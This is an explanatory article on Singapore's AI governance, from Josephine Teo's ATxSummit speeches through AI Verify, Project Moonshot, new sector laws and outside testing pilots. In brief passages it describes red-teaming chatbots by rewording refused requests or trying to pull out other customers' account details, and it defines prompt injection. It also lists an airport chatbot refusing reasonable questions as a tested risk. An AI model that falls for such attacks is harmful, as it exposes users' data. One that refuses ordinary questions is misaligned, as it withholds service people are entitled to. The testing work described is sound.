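# Josephine Teo's ATxSummit speeches and Singapore's approach to AI governance, 2021 to 2026

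## The first speeches, 2021 to 2023: trust, self-testing and "AI for the public good"

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, speaks for the government on artificial intelligence. She has given a speech on the subject every year since 2021 at Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG), a technology event. In these speeches she has set out Singapore's approach, which is to publish voluntary guidance and testing tools first and to legislate against particular harms where the government finds a gap in existing law. Singapore has not passed a law like the European Union's AI Act, which covers all sectors. Teo has also argued that small states need a say in international rules.

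Teo took over the ministry on 15 May 2021 after three years as Minister for Manpower, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo*. It was then called the Ministry of Communications and Information, and took its present name, usually shortened to MDDI, in July 2024. The ministry oversees the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that writes the country's AI frameworks and builds its testing tools. IMDA also acts as the privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), and published its earliest AI guidance under that name.

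IMDA organises ATxSG with the events company Informa. An IMDA press release from June 2023, reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, describes two main parts. The ATxSummit is an invitation-only event for ministers, company heads and researchers, and ATxEnterprise is a set of trade exhibitions and conferences. Teo gave her AI speeches from 2021 to 2024 at the ATxAI Conference, a specialist event within the programme. Her 2025 and 2026 speeches opened the ATxSummit.

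### The voluntary framework Teo inherited

Singapore's AI governance policy predates Teo's time in office. Her predecessor, S Iswaran, was minister when Singapore released PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. The framework rests on two principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be "human-centric", with people's safety and well-being as the primary considerations. Most of the document turns those principles into company procedure.

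Under the framework, a company should make named staff responsible for each AI system and train them for the role. It should decide how much human involvement each kind of decision needs, know where its data came from, check the data for bias, and keep monitoring the model once it is in use. It should also tell customers that AI is involved and have a policy on what explanations to give them. For instance, a rejected loan applicant might be told that they would have been approved with 15% less debt, which most people would find more useful than a description of the algorithm.

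The most developed part concerns human involvement. PDPC distinguishes three arrangements:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI only recommends, and a person must act before anything happens, as when a doctor makes the final diagnosis.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** the AI runs while a person can adjust it, as a driver does with a navigation system.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the AI decides without any human override.

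To choose among them, a company places the decision on a grid according to how likely it is to harm the individual and how severe that harm would be. PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations. A bad recommendation does little damage because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave humans out. It should still review that choice, because the system might push sugary drinks at particular customers while public concern about diabetes is rising. PDPC admits that this example is easy. DBS Bank applied the grid to a harder case, an anti-money-laundering model, and chose human-over-the-loop, Computer Weekly reported.

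Companies do not have to adopt any of this, and doing so does not excuse them from existing law. The main legal incentive is that adoption helps a company demonstrate responsible data practices. The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) added industry examples and advised companies to consider whether a harm is reversible. It also limited audits of the algorithms themselves to cases where a regulator requests one as part of an investigation, so the design never included routine outside inspection. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, describe the approach as voluntary or "quasi" regulation and stress that the government can legislate quickly when it wants to.

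### 2021: trust as a condition of growth

On 14 July 2021, two months into the job, Teo (2021) gave the economic case for AI governance in *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*. She said that data breaches, hacking and identity theft were eroding confidence in digital transactions, and that distrust of AI was growing as companies began to use it for medical diagnosis and credit scoring. She warned that "a deficit of trust will eventually impede growth", and added that trust was worth upholding for its own sake.

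The economic claim was a forecast, and it runs counter to figures in the same speech. In 2020 Singapore's economy shrank by 5.4% while its information and media sector grew by 4.8%. It is also not obvious that Singaporeans distrusted AI in particular. Teo offered no measurement of her own. Allen and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which over 67% of respondents had used generative AI and 69% of those users called the experience positive, but this is weak evidence because the survey had only 210 respondents and came two years after the speech.

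Foreign regulation is a firmer explanation for what she announced. *AI Verify*, an explainer by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, links Singapore's interest in testing to the European Commission's moves from 2020 towards an AI law that could also bind companies outside Europe. A country of Singapore's size would probably have to accept such rules as written, but it could help its companies show compliance with several sets of rules at once. Teo said she wanted Singapore's tests to work with "emerging global regulatory requirements".

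She promised that the government would spend another S$50 million over five years on "digital trust" research, which included ways to analyse data without exposing it, verify identity, and test and audit products. She also promised that Singapore would develop a minimum viable product (a first version with just enough features for early users) for testing and certifying AI systems.

### 2022: governance that eases the use of AI

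Both promises had produced something by the next conference, on 1 June 2022. Teo (2022) announced in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference* that the research money would go to a new Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022) names IMDA and the National Research Foundation as the funders. The centre was to support university research, help companies bring the results to market, run a trial environment for data sharing and train 100 researchers. Part of its work was on algorithms for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy, which suggests that the science of testing was still unsettled.

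Teo also said more clearly than before that governance was meant to make safe and ethical use of AI easier, "not to inhibit the use of AI". The government wanted "a balanced approach towards regulations", she said. She announced no new legal duty, and in practice the approach consisted of guidance on the risks, sector guidelines for finance and healthcare, and assurance tools, which produce evidence that an AI system behaves as its owner says it does.

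The main tool was AI Verify. Teo told the conference that she had launched it "last week at Davos", and the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) also places the launch at Davos. In her 2025 speech, she said it was launched at ATx. The 2022 documents are more reliable because they date from the time of the launch.

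### How AI Verify worked

AI Verify combined a list of principles with software for checking a system against them. The government's explanation at launch, *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, covers eight principles. The software tested three of them, and documents were required for all eight.

| Principle | Software test | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | None | Information for affected people on intended use, limits and risks |
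| Explainability | How much each input contributes to the output | Reasons for the choice of model |
| Repeatability | None | Records of where the model and data came from |
| Safety | None | Risk assessments and decisions on acceptable remaining risk |
| Robustness | Performance on unexpected input | Review of what could degrade performance, including attacks |
| Fairness | Output for sensitive groups against the true outcomes | Strategy for choosing a fairness measure |
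| Accountability | None | Evidence of management oversight |
| Human agency and oversight | None | Evidence that people can take control |

The Future of Privacy Forum counts eleven principles because it includes security, data governance and "inclusive growth", which the framework listed but did not yet have checks for. By June 2023, all eleven principles had checks, 85 in total.

A company ran the toolkit on its own computers, so it did not have to send its model or data elsewhere. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, a guide from the body that took over the tool in 2023, describes the technical part as black-box testing. The company loads the finished model as a file, together with test data, and the software examines the outputs without inspecting the model's internals. It assesses explainability by estimating how much each input, such as income or age, raised or lowered the prediction.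 It assesses robustness by altering the test data and measuring the loss of accuracy, and fairness by comparing the model's results between groups that the company has named as sensitive. Staff then mark each item on the checklist "yes" (with documentary evidence), "no" or "not applicable". The toolkit combines the test results and checklist answers in a report for managers, business partners or customers.

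The fairness test needs the most judgement, because there are more than 20 measures of fairness and no model can satisfy them all. The AI Verify Foundation gives users a decision tree for choosing a measure, and illustrates it with an employer whose model predicts which applicants will get a job. The employer cares most that qualified people receive offers, and a human makes the final decision. In this case the tree leads to "true positive rate parity", which measures the difference between groups in the share of qualified people the model picks.

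For example, suppose that 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply, and the model picks 80 of the men and 68 of the women. The rates are 0.80 and 0.68, a gap of 0.12 against women. Suppose the model also picks 20 unqualified men and 17 unqualified women. Then 80 of the 100 men it picked are qualified, as are 68 of the 85 women, so the share is 80% for both groups. The gap is therefore zero on another measure, "positive predictive value parity". The model looks biased or fair depending on which measure the employer chooses, and AI Verify set no threshold for an unacceptable gap.

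X0PA, a recruitment software company, ran this kind of test on a real product. It was one of ten organisations that tried the toolkit or gave feedback on it before launch. AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, which contains no figures, describes how X0PA spent about two weeks learning the tool, built a process for feeding it data, and used the fairness measures to find where bias might arise and to help choose features for its shortlisting model.

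AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a specimen report on a mock model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The differences between the genders are small, at most 0.04 on the two measures selected. Accuracy is 50% on the original test data, which is poor for a prediction with only two possible outcomes, and 26% after the software alters the data. On the checklist, the fictional company answers "yes" 32 times, "no" 29 times and "not applicable" 24 times. The report recommends work on robustness but gives no overall verdict. On fairness, it recommends no further action if the company itself considers the gap negligible and acceptable.

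IMDA acknowledged that AI Verify did not define ethical standards and that a completed test did not guarantee that a system was safe or free of bias. The toolkit could handle only fairly conventional models, those that sort cases into classes or predict a number. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that it "cannot test generative AI", the kind of system that produces text or images, which was by then attracting the most interest. Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit, followed in 2024.

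### 2023: electricity and the public good

ChatGPT came out between the second speech and the third, and the tone changed. On 7 June 2023, Teo (2023), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI with electricity. Just as electricity becomes useful by powering appliances, AI becomes valuable through its uses, supplying something like human intelligence at a far lower cost. She said this mattered especially to Singapore, where human capital "makes all the difference". She also said AI needs guardrails because it can do harm when misused, just as appliances can electrocute people.

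The comparison supports more regulation than Teo used it to argue for. Few countries leave electrical safety to voluntary self-assessment, and wiring rules and appliance standards are commonly compulsory. She turned to road safety to make the point that brakes and seatbelts give people the confidence to drive.

Most of the speech was about what she called "AI for the Public Good", and most of her examples came from government. Since 2015, agencies had used machine learning to send residents' complaints about broken swings and lampposts to the right people. Customs officers used AI to spot anomalies in scanned cargo, and a detection tool checked 120,000 websites a day for phishing. Teo hoped to see more AI in managing buildings' energy use and in healthcare, with one in four Singaporeans expected to be over 65 by 2030. She argued that the government, which also wrote guidance on AI, should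 lead in trying out the technology and adopting it widely, because it can see the scale of public problems and has the resources to experiment.

She then announced that Singapore would make AI Verify open source and set up a non-profit AI Verify Foundation to develop it. IMDA's release lists seven premier members who would set the foundation's direction: IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. More than 50 general members also joined, including Adobe, DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines. There was good reason to include these companies, because testing methods were immature and the companies had much of the expertise. Including them also gave several large AI suppliers a leading say in how a test for AI would develop.

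According to the same release, Singapore did not "currently intend to implement general AI regulation". IMDA reasoned that regulation works only once the technical tools and standards behind it are ready, and AI Verify was meant to help get them ready.

### Is self-assessment good evidence?

Teo described AI Verify in 2022 as a way for owners to show that their systems "meet performance benchmarks they have declared". The obvious objection is that this proves little to anyone else. Soon after the launch, a writer at the Singapore news site Vulcan Post asked how anyone could be sure that the data going into a self-assessment was accurate. Even with accurate data and honest answers, a company could get a flattering report, because it also names the sensitive groups, answers the questions that select the fairness measure, marks its own checklist and decides whether a gap matters.

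The government conceded much of this in its official explanation of 2022, writing that "Voluntary self-assessment is a start". It expected independent testers to follow, along with certification bodies that would approve the testers' reports. As more companies used the tool, IMDA would also collect their results and work out with them what counts as acceptable in each industry. In the meantime, self-testing had the advantage that companies didn't have to share confidential models and data.

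This is a fair defence of a first version. But in 2021 Teo had promised a product for testing *and certification*, and certification was still only a plan at launch. The plan for benchmarks depended on wide use of a voluntary tool. Until certification and benchmarks existed, an AI Verify report was probably most useful inside the company that produced it, where managers would see 29 unmet checks, and least useful to a customer or rejected job applicant who could not repeat the test.

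It is hard to say how many companies used AI Verify. In 2023 Teo cited "interest from over 50 companies", which doesn't show how many had completed tests. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* listed seven user stories in May 2025, three years after the launch. Two are about Singapore Airlines, and another describes a testing firm's contributions to the code.

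## The 2024 speech: why Singapore had no general AI law

On 31 May 2024, six weeks before the European Union published its AI Act, Teo told the ATxAI Conference that Singapore's government had not introduced "an overarching AI law" and had "no immediate plans to do so" (Teo, 2024, *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*). She said citizens wanted more protection from AI, while businesses worried that more protection would mean less innovation. She rejected that trade-off and argued that good governance makes innovation last.

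Teo gave three reasons for not having a general AI law. Existing laws covered some of the harms, amending a law was sometimes more efficient than writing a new one, and nobody yet knew enough about preventing AI harms to write good rules. Only the lack of knowledge explains why a law might come later, since Singapore would never need one if existing and amended laws were enough.

### Existing laws and amended ones

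Her first example was fake news. Singapore's online falsehoods law, known as POFMA, lets the government issue correction notices when it judges this to be in the public interest, whether a person or an AI system wrote the story. But in September 2024 the ministry introduced a bill on faked election material. MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) explains that POFMA could deal with individual falsehoods, but that "targeted levers" were needed against deepfakes (realistic faked images, audio or video) of candidates.

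Teo's other example was hiring software. She said many employers in Singapore did not yet intend to use AI for recruitment, mostly because they feared biased results. Those who did use it would be accountable for bias under fair employment guidelines and a forthcoming workplace fairness law. But Parliament had not passed that law in May 2024, and Fisher Phillips' *Get Ready for Singapore's New Antidiscrimination Law* notes that its principles had previously appeared only in the guidelines. Hiring was therefore a weaker example of existing law than fake news.

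Teo used "sextortion", in which someone threatens to distribute intimate images of a victim, to show that an amendment can be enough. A faked image can cause as much distress as a real one, so when the government added a specific offence to the Penal Code, it covered both. Parliament amended the code again in 2025. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the new provisions make enforcement easier when someone uses AI to generate a wholly synthetic image of a person, and when child abuse material does not involve an actual child. The second amendment supports Teo's claim that Singapore can patch its laws, but also suggests that the patches will need regular revision as the technology changes.

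### The comparison with road safety

Laws against fake news and sextortion mostly deal with harm after it occurs. Teo said preventing harm through the design of AI systems was "quite another" matter, and compared it to road safety. She had used the comparison in 2023 to argue that brakes and seatbelts give people the confidence to drive, but in 2024 she used it to explain why Singapore had no general AI law. Traffic rules, speed limits, seatbelts and airbags now work together to protect road users, but when cars first went on mass sale, people did not understand all the risks or know which measures would reduce them. She said there was "no short-cut", and expected research to give new AI laws a stronger basis in evidence.

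The history of the car only partly supports her argument. Governments couldn't require seatbelts before engineers had developed them, and many countries did so only from the 1970s. But Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 already required owners to register their cars and set a speed limit of 20 miles per hour, long before anyone could measure how many lives either rule would save. Simple rules can be worth having while the engineering is immature, and Teo did not discuss whether any such rules existed for AI. She also left out the harm done by waiting, which with cars was a large number of deaths. By September 2026 she was comparing AI with civil aviation, a much more tightly regulated industry (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

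### Research and guidance alongside the law

Teo grouped Singapore's policies into three categories: laws and regulations, research into risks and ways to reduce them, and practical guidance with testing tools. She called regulation "necessary and insufficient" in a fast-moving field.

The evidence Teo wanted would come from research. In December 2023, leading researchers at the Singapore Conference on AI had drawn up 12 questions for the field, many of them about reliability, fairness and safety. A new Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety was building prototypes to detect toxic language, deepfake videos and scam messages. Teo also announced that the Digital Trust Centre, an existing university centre, was now Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Several governments were setting up such institutes to study the risks of advanced AI, and Singapore's would join their international network.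 Teo did not mention any power to inspect companies' models.

For practical guidance, Singapore extended its voluntary framework to generative AI. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published a draft of the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in early 2024 and the final version that May. It has nine "dimensions":

- **Accountability:** deciding who is responsible to users when something goes wrong.
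- **Data:** using good training data and dealing with disputes over personal or copyrighted material.
- **Trusted development and deployment:** carrying out basic safety measures and disclosing them.
- **Incident reporting:** telling the right people about failures and fixing them.
- **Testing and assurance:** having outsiders test systems against common standards.
- **Security:** protecting models from new kinds of attack.
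- **Content provenance:** showing where content came from, for example with a label or watermark.
- **Safety and alignment research:** improving methods for making models behave as people intend.
- **AI for the public good:** widening access to AI and training workers to use it.

According to Allen and colleagues, the framework calls for developers to disclose information in a standard form so that customers can compare models, with stricter requirements for models that affect national security or society. It also raises the possibility of no-fault insurance, which would compensate people harmed by AI without requiring them to prove who was to blame. Linklaters' *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI 2024* notes that some of the policy recommendations, if adopted, could move Singapore towards binding AI law. However, the framework was guidance and created no new duties.

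Companies played a large part in this work. Teo had explained why in September 2023, in remarks published as MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo at Tallinn Digital Summit* (2023). She said a government must understand a technology well but will never know "the deepest aspects" of how it works, so it should involve the developers in finding solutions. This is reasonable, although it means large AI suppliers, through the AI Verify Foundation, helped write the alternative to strict rules.

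### How Project Moonshot works

AI Verify could not test generative AI, so on the day of the speech the Foundation released a public trial version of Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that could. Testing a chatbot's answers to open questions requires other methods because such questions rarely have a single correct answer.

Moonshot combines benchmarking, red-teaming and recommended baselines on one platform. In benchmarking, a company gives a model a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers, so it can compare different models or successive versions of the same one. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, for example by rewording a request it has refused. The recommended baselines help the company decide which tests to run. The toolkit works on both foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build on, and the applications built with them.

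A bank choosing between two models for a customer-service chatbot could run the same benchmark on both and reject the one that more often gives toxic answers. After building the chatbot, it could ask testers to try to extract another customer's account details. A general benchmark would probably miss this risk because it depends on how the bank has connected the model to its records. The bank could then fix any weakness the testers found and run the tests again. DataRobot, Resaro and Singtel, all members of the Foundation, helped to validate the toolkit before its release.

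Teo also announced that the Foundation would develop a common benchmark for large language models with MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The benchmark would check for hateful, toxic and violent content "regardless of the context or use cases". A common test lets customers in different countries compare results. But Teo said in the same speech that AI can be used in countless ways, "each with their own contexts". A context-free benchmark is better evidence about a model than about a particular product, because a model that never produces hate speech could still recommend the wrong dose to a patient.

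Teo overstated what testing could do when she said that the recruitment software company X0PA used AI Verify "to ensure that their AI systems are free from bias". IMDA had acknowledged that a completed test did not guarantee this.

### The laws she foretold

Teo told the conference that the government intended to legislate on deepfakes, online harms, digital infrastructure and workplace fairness. By October 2026 Parliament had passed laws on all four.

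The election deepfake law came first. In July 2024, *Singapore minister says future without international AI framework 'messy'* (Kok, 2024) reported Teo's view that elections needed specific laws against deepfakes. Parliament passed one on 15 October. From the formal calling of an election until polls close, the law bans publishing online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The ban covers AI-generated material as well as older methods such as Photoshop and dubbing. The official in charge of the election can order people, social media services and internet providers to remove or block the material. Baker McKenzie puts the maximum penalties at S$1,000 and 12 months in prison for individuals, and S$1 million for social media platforms.

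According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), this was the first time the words "artificial intelligence" had appeared in Singapore's legislation. The law came into operation in January 2025, and the ban first applied during the general election, from 15 April to 3 May 2025. The law protects only candidates, and only during election campaigns.

Help for victims of online harms took longer. Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025, and an Online Safety Commission began work on 29 June 2026. The Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026) explains that the commissioner can order the person who posted harmful content, the administrator of the group or page, or the platform to act, for instance by taking it down. Victims can also sue for damages. Administrators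 and platforms must take reasonable measures once someone notifies them of the harm.

The Act covers 13 kinds of harm, but the commission started with five: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details), harassment and stalking. The provision closest to Teo's concern about deepfakes is one of the Act's new grounds for a lawsuit, "inauthentic material abuse", which covers AI-generated material. The commission left it for a later phase.

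The workplace fairness law is further from taking effect. Parliament passed it in two parts, on 8 January and 4 November 2025, and the Ministry of Manpower's *Workplace Fairness (Dispute Resolution) Bill Provides Framework For Resolving Workplace Discrimination Disputes* gives a target date of the end of 2027. The law will bar employers from making adverse employment decisions based on protected characteristics and require them to have a grievance procedure. Workers will have to try mediation before taking a complaint to a tribunal or the High Court. The law should apply to biased software as well as biased managers, as Teo said it would, but someone the software filters out may have no reason to suspect discrimination.

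The Digital Infrastructure Bill passed on 7 October 2026. It regulates the data centres and cloud services that AI and much else depend on, but not AI models. Large operators will need a licence and must prepare for disruptions and report incidents to IMDA. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*, reports fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

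This last law is perhaps the best guide to how Singapore might come to regulate AI. IMDA had already issued voluntary guidelines for cloud services and data centres. MDDI concluded in *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) that "a common statutory baseline" was needed to get consistent results across the sector. It cited a series of failures, including one in October 2023 when a data centre's cooling system broke down and 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions failed. Parliament passed the bill three years after that breakdown.

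### What sector laws and voluntary guidance leave out

The new laws support Teo's claim that Singapore can deal with particular harms one at a time. But none of them requires a company to test an AI system before deploying it. Such testing, which Teo described as the difficult part of the policy, still depends on voluntary guidance.

Compensation is another weak point. Allen and colleagues point out that Singapore has no product liability law, which would make manufacturers responsible for defective products. Someone injured by an AI system has to rely on sale-of-goods law, a contract or the law of negligence. Negligence requires proof that somebody was careless, which can be hard to show when several companies have contributed to a system whose decisions none of them can fully explain. Answering a parliamentary question, MDDI said that courts could apply existing principles of contract and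 tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), but that it would study whether there were "any accountability gaps". IMDA addressed part of the problem in a May 2026 discussion paper on liability for AI agents.

Allen and colleagues also describe a comparison of six jurisdictions' approaches to generative AI against a list of 15 governance processes. Singapore did well on testing models and was the only jurisdiction to deal fully with toxic output. It had significant gaps in five processes, including users' rights and control over their data. The count of five is approximate because the article lists one process as both partly covered and a gap.

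In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Manoj Harjani argues that discussion of AI governance has concentrated on unintended harm such as bias and has neglected people who deliberately misuse or attack AI systems, for example by fooling a face-recognition lock. He finds it unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are sufficient. In a reply in the same publication, *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, the director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law argues that soft regulation is a decision to let market actors build most of the infrastructure and "is not neutrality". The director adds that Singapore may need harder rules in particular sectors as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale.

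Teo wanted to base future laws on evidence, but a company following voluntary guidance does not have to tell anyone what went wrong. The generative AI framework only recommends incident reporting, whereas data centres will have to report incidents under their licences. Tribunals and the High Court will hear workplace discrimination claims in private, so the public may learn little from any cases about hiring software. Singapore could have required reports of serious AI incidents without first knowing how to prevent them, and the reports would have provided some of the evidence Teo said was missing.

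### The case for waiting

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman described the choice Singapore faced in NUS's *Regulating robots in the age of AI* (2021). He explained that regulating early is easier, but lawmakers do not yet know which harms they are trying to stop. If they wait, the harms become clearer but regulating becomes harder. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Chesterman (2023) concluded that the question for new technologies is when to regulate them, rather than whether to.

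A small country has extra reasons to wait. If its rules are too strict, companies can easily take their work elsewhere. Allen and colleagues add that Singapore imports most of its technology and, by waiting, may avoid rules that conflict with those of the United States, the EU or China. They also think strict AI legislation is probably the hardest kind of regulation to get right, partly because AI is difficult to define.

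Singapore's government can legislate quickly, which makes it less risky to wait before passing a general AI law. Parliament passed the election deepfake bill and the Digital Infrastructure Bill each within about five weeks of its introduction. Preparing a bill takes much longer, though. Teo had announced the infrastructure law by May 2024, more than two years before Parliament passed it.

The EU's experience is the best support for her argument. Its AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, banning some uses and setting detailed requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Companies were meant to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, cites this delay as one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated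 products, August 2028. The delay fits IMDA's 2023 argument that standards should come before regulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" by postponing the rules.

Not all of the Act was premature. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and most of its other rules since August 2026. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, lists tools that sort job applications among the high-risk systems, which must keep activity logs and meet accuracy and robustness requirements from late 2027. Singapore's workplace fairness law should take effect at about the same time. The EU will regulate how hiring software works before an employer uses it, while Singapore will give workers a way to complain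 about discrimination afterwards. If the EU's standards are ready by then, its approach will probably do more for applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

Chesterman has become less patient. In July 2026, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for an international AI agency. The text published by Singapore Law Watch warns that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate and that national regulation is "necessary but insufficient". The proposal challenges the assumption that there is time to collect the evidence first, though it is not an argument for a Singaporean AI Act. Singapore still had no general AI law in October 2026, when Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

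## The 2025 speech: outside testing, shared standards and the voice of small states

In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, delivered on 28 May, Teo (2025) spent more time on the uses of AI than on its risks. She reported that about 50,000 public officers, a third of the total, used the government's own version of ChatGPT each month. She kept to her earlier position on governance, saying that good governance "enables and encourages innovation" because people adopt AI more readily when they have some protection against its harms.

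She also admitted that the science of AI safety "still has quite some way to go" before it can deal with the risks effectively. She gave this as the reason for Singapore's "practical and risk-based approach", which combines testing tools with targeted laws.

The weakness of the science could also support the opposite policy: a government might keep a system out of hospitals and banks until somebody can test it reliably. Teo addressed this kind of argument in February 2026, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026). She said that poorly targeted requirements could give citizens "a false promise" of protection, and that it was more pragmatic to start with imperfect tests and improve them. That risk is a good reason to write rules carefully, but a voluntary test that misses a serious fault also gives false reassurance.

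Teo ended the 2025 speech by saying that countries were racing against people who abuse AI and against "powerful incentives to take excessive risks with AI", rather than against each other. She did not say who had these incentives, but presumably she meant developers, who gain from releasing a model before their rivals do, and perhaps governments that want to attract developers. Singapore's government is one of these, since it aims to make the country a leading AI hub, as Teo said a year later in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026). Voluntary testing does little to counter such incentives, because a company in a hurry can skip the test.

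### AI Verify and the US framework

IMDA released an updated AI Verify framework the day after the speech. The new version also covers risks from generative AI, including leaks of personal data, toxic output and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). It keeps the 11 principles, but AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks, up from 85 in 2023.

Each check consists of a process and the evidence for it. For instance, a company should write an internal policy on what to tell consumers about its AI system, and the policy document is the evidence. A company could complete many of these checks without finding out whether its chatbot gives correct answers. To find that out, it needs technical tests, such as those in Project Moonshot.

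Teo also announced that Singapore had mapped the enhanced framework to its counterpart from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She said this would make it easier for companies working in both countries to meet their "AI safety obligations". "Obligations" is too strong, because AI Verify is voluntary and *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's framework as intended for voluntary use.

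NIST (2025) published the mapping as a seven-page table. Suppose a Singaporean company wants to sell a chatbot to an American bank, and the bank asks whether the company follows NIST's guidance on generative AI. One of NIST's suggested actions, GV-1.2-001, concerns policies for documenting where training data and generated content came from. The table matches this action to two AI Verify checks on transparency and one on data governance. If the company has already completed those three checks, it can start from the same documents. The table covers more than 200 actions, so companies could save considerable staff time.

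The bank would still have to decide whether the documents were adequate and whether the chatbot worked. Some matches are also loose. A single accountability check, number 9.10.1, is matched to 19 NIST actions, and one set of documents is unlikely to satisfy them all. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the web page that lists such tables, names IMDA as the provider of this one. The page warns that a listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other.

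### Outsiders test 17 applications

The Global AI Assurance Pilot came closer to answering the main objection to AI Verify, which was that companies tested their own systems. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the pilot in February 2025 and published the findings at the May summit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Taiwan.

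The rules barred organisations from testing applications they had built or deployed. Testers had to examine the whole application, not only the model underneath it. The application had to be in use or being prepared for use, which ruled out experiments. Some participants found their own partners, and the Foundation matched the others.

| Application | Organisation | Tester | A risk that mattered |
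|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical reports | Changi General Hospital | Softserve | Wrong facts or follow-up advice for a patient |
| Draft emails to wealth management clients | Standard Chartered | PwC | Invented facts and breaches of the rules on investment advice |
| Airport chatbot | Changi Airport | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Unsafe content, or refusal of reasonable questions |
| Screening of job candidates | MIND Interview | Fairly | Bias by sex and race |
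| Rewriting of software code | NCS | Parasoft | Poor or insecure code |

Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers were the most common concern, in at least 15 of the 17 cases. Testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check for harmful content, because a general benchmark cannot show whether a chatbot has correctly read a company's own documents. This supports the criticism of the context-free benchmark Teo announced in 2024.

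Testers usually had to create suitable data. Resaro, for example, took 100 ordinary queries to Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant, then removed values and inserted errors to see how this affected its performance. The Foundation advises testers to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. When Quantpi tested an investment research assistant, it measured the search stage separately. If that stage retrieves the wrong document, the answer will probably be wrong however well the model writes.

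Most testers had a second language model grade at least some of the answers, since people cannot read thousands of them. The Foundation considers these automated judges necessary for large-scale testing but warns that they must be carefully designed and compared with human judgements. Participants stressed the role of human experts at every stage, which suggests that good testing will remain fairly expensive.

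The pilot was a clear improvement on self-assessment, but the deploying companies still chose which risks mattered, and IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the results. They learned how to test these applications, but the public did not find out whether any of the 17 was fit for use.

### From the sandbox to accredited testers

A permanent version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025. MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) notes that it expanded the scope to include AI agents and risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in its input. The sandbox is a matching and advice service rather than a protected place to experiment, as the word usually means, and testing takes place on the systems of the company or its tester.

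The Foundation's terms favour companies that are nervous about taking part. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay confidential, and regulators may observe unless the participant objects. Participants must publish some details of their methods. The government planned to pay part of the testers' fees but did not expect regulators to certify any application. These terms probably bring in more companies but also keep failures from the regulators who could learn most from them.

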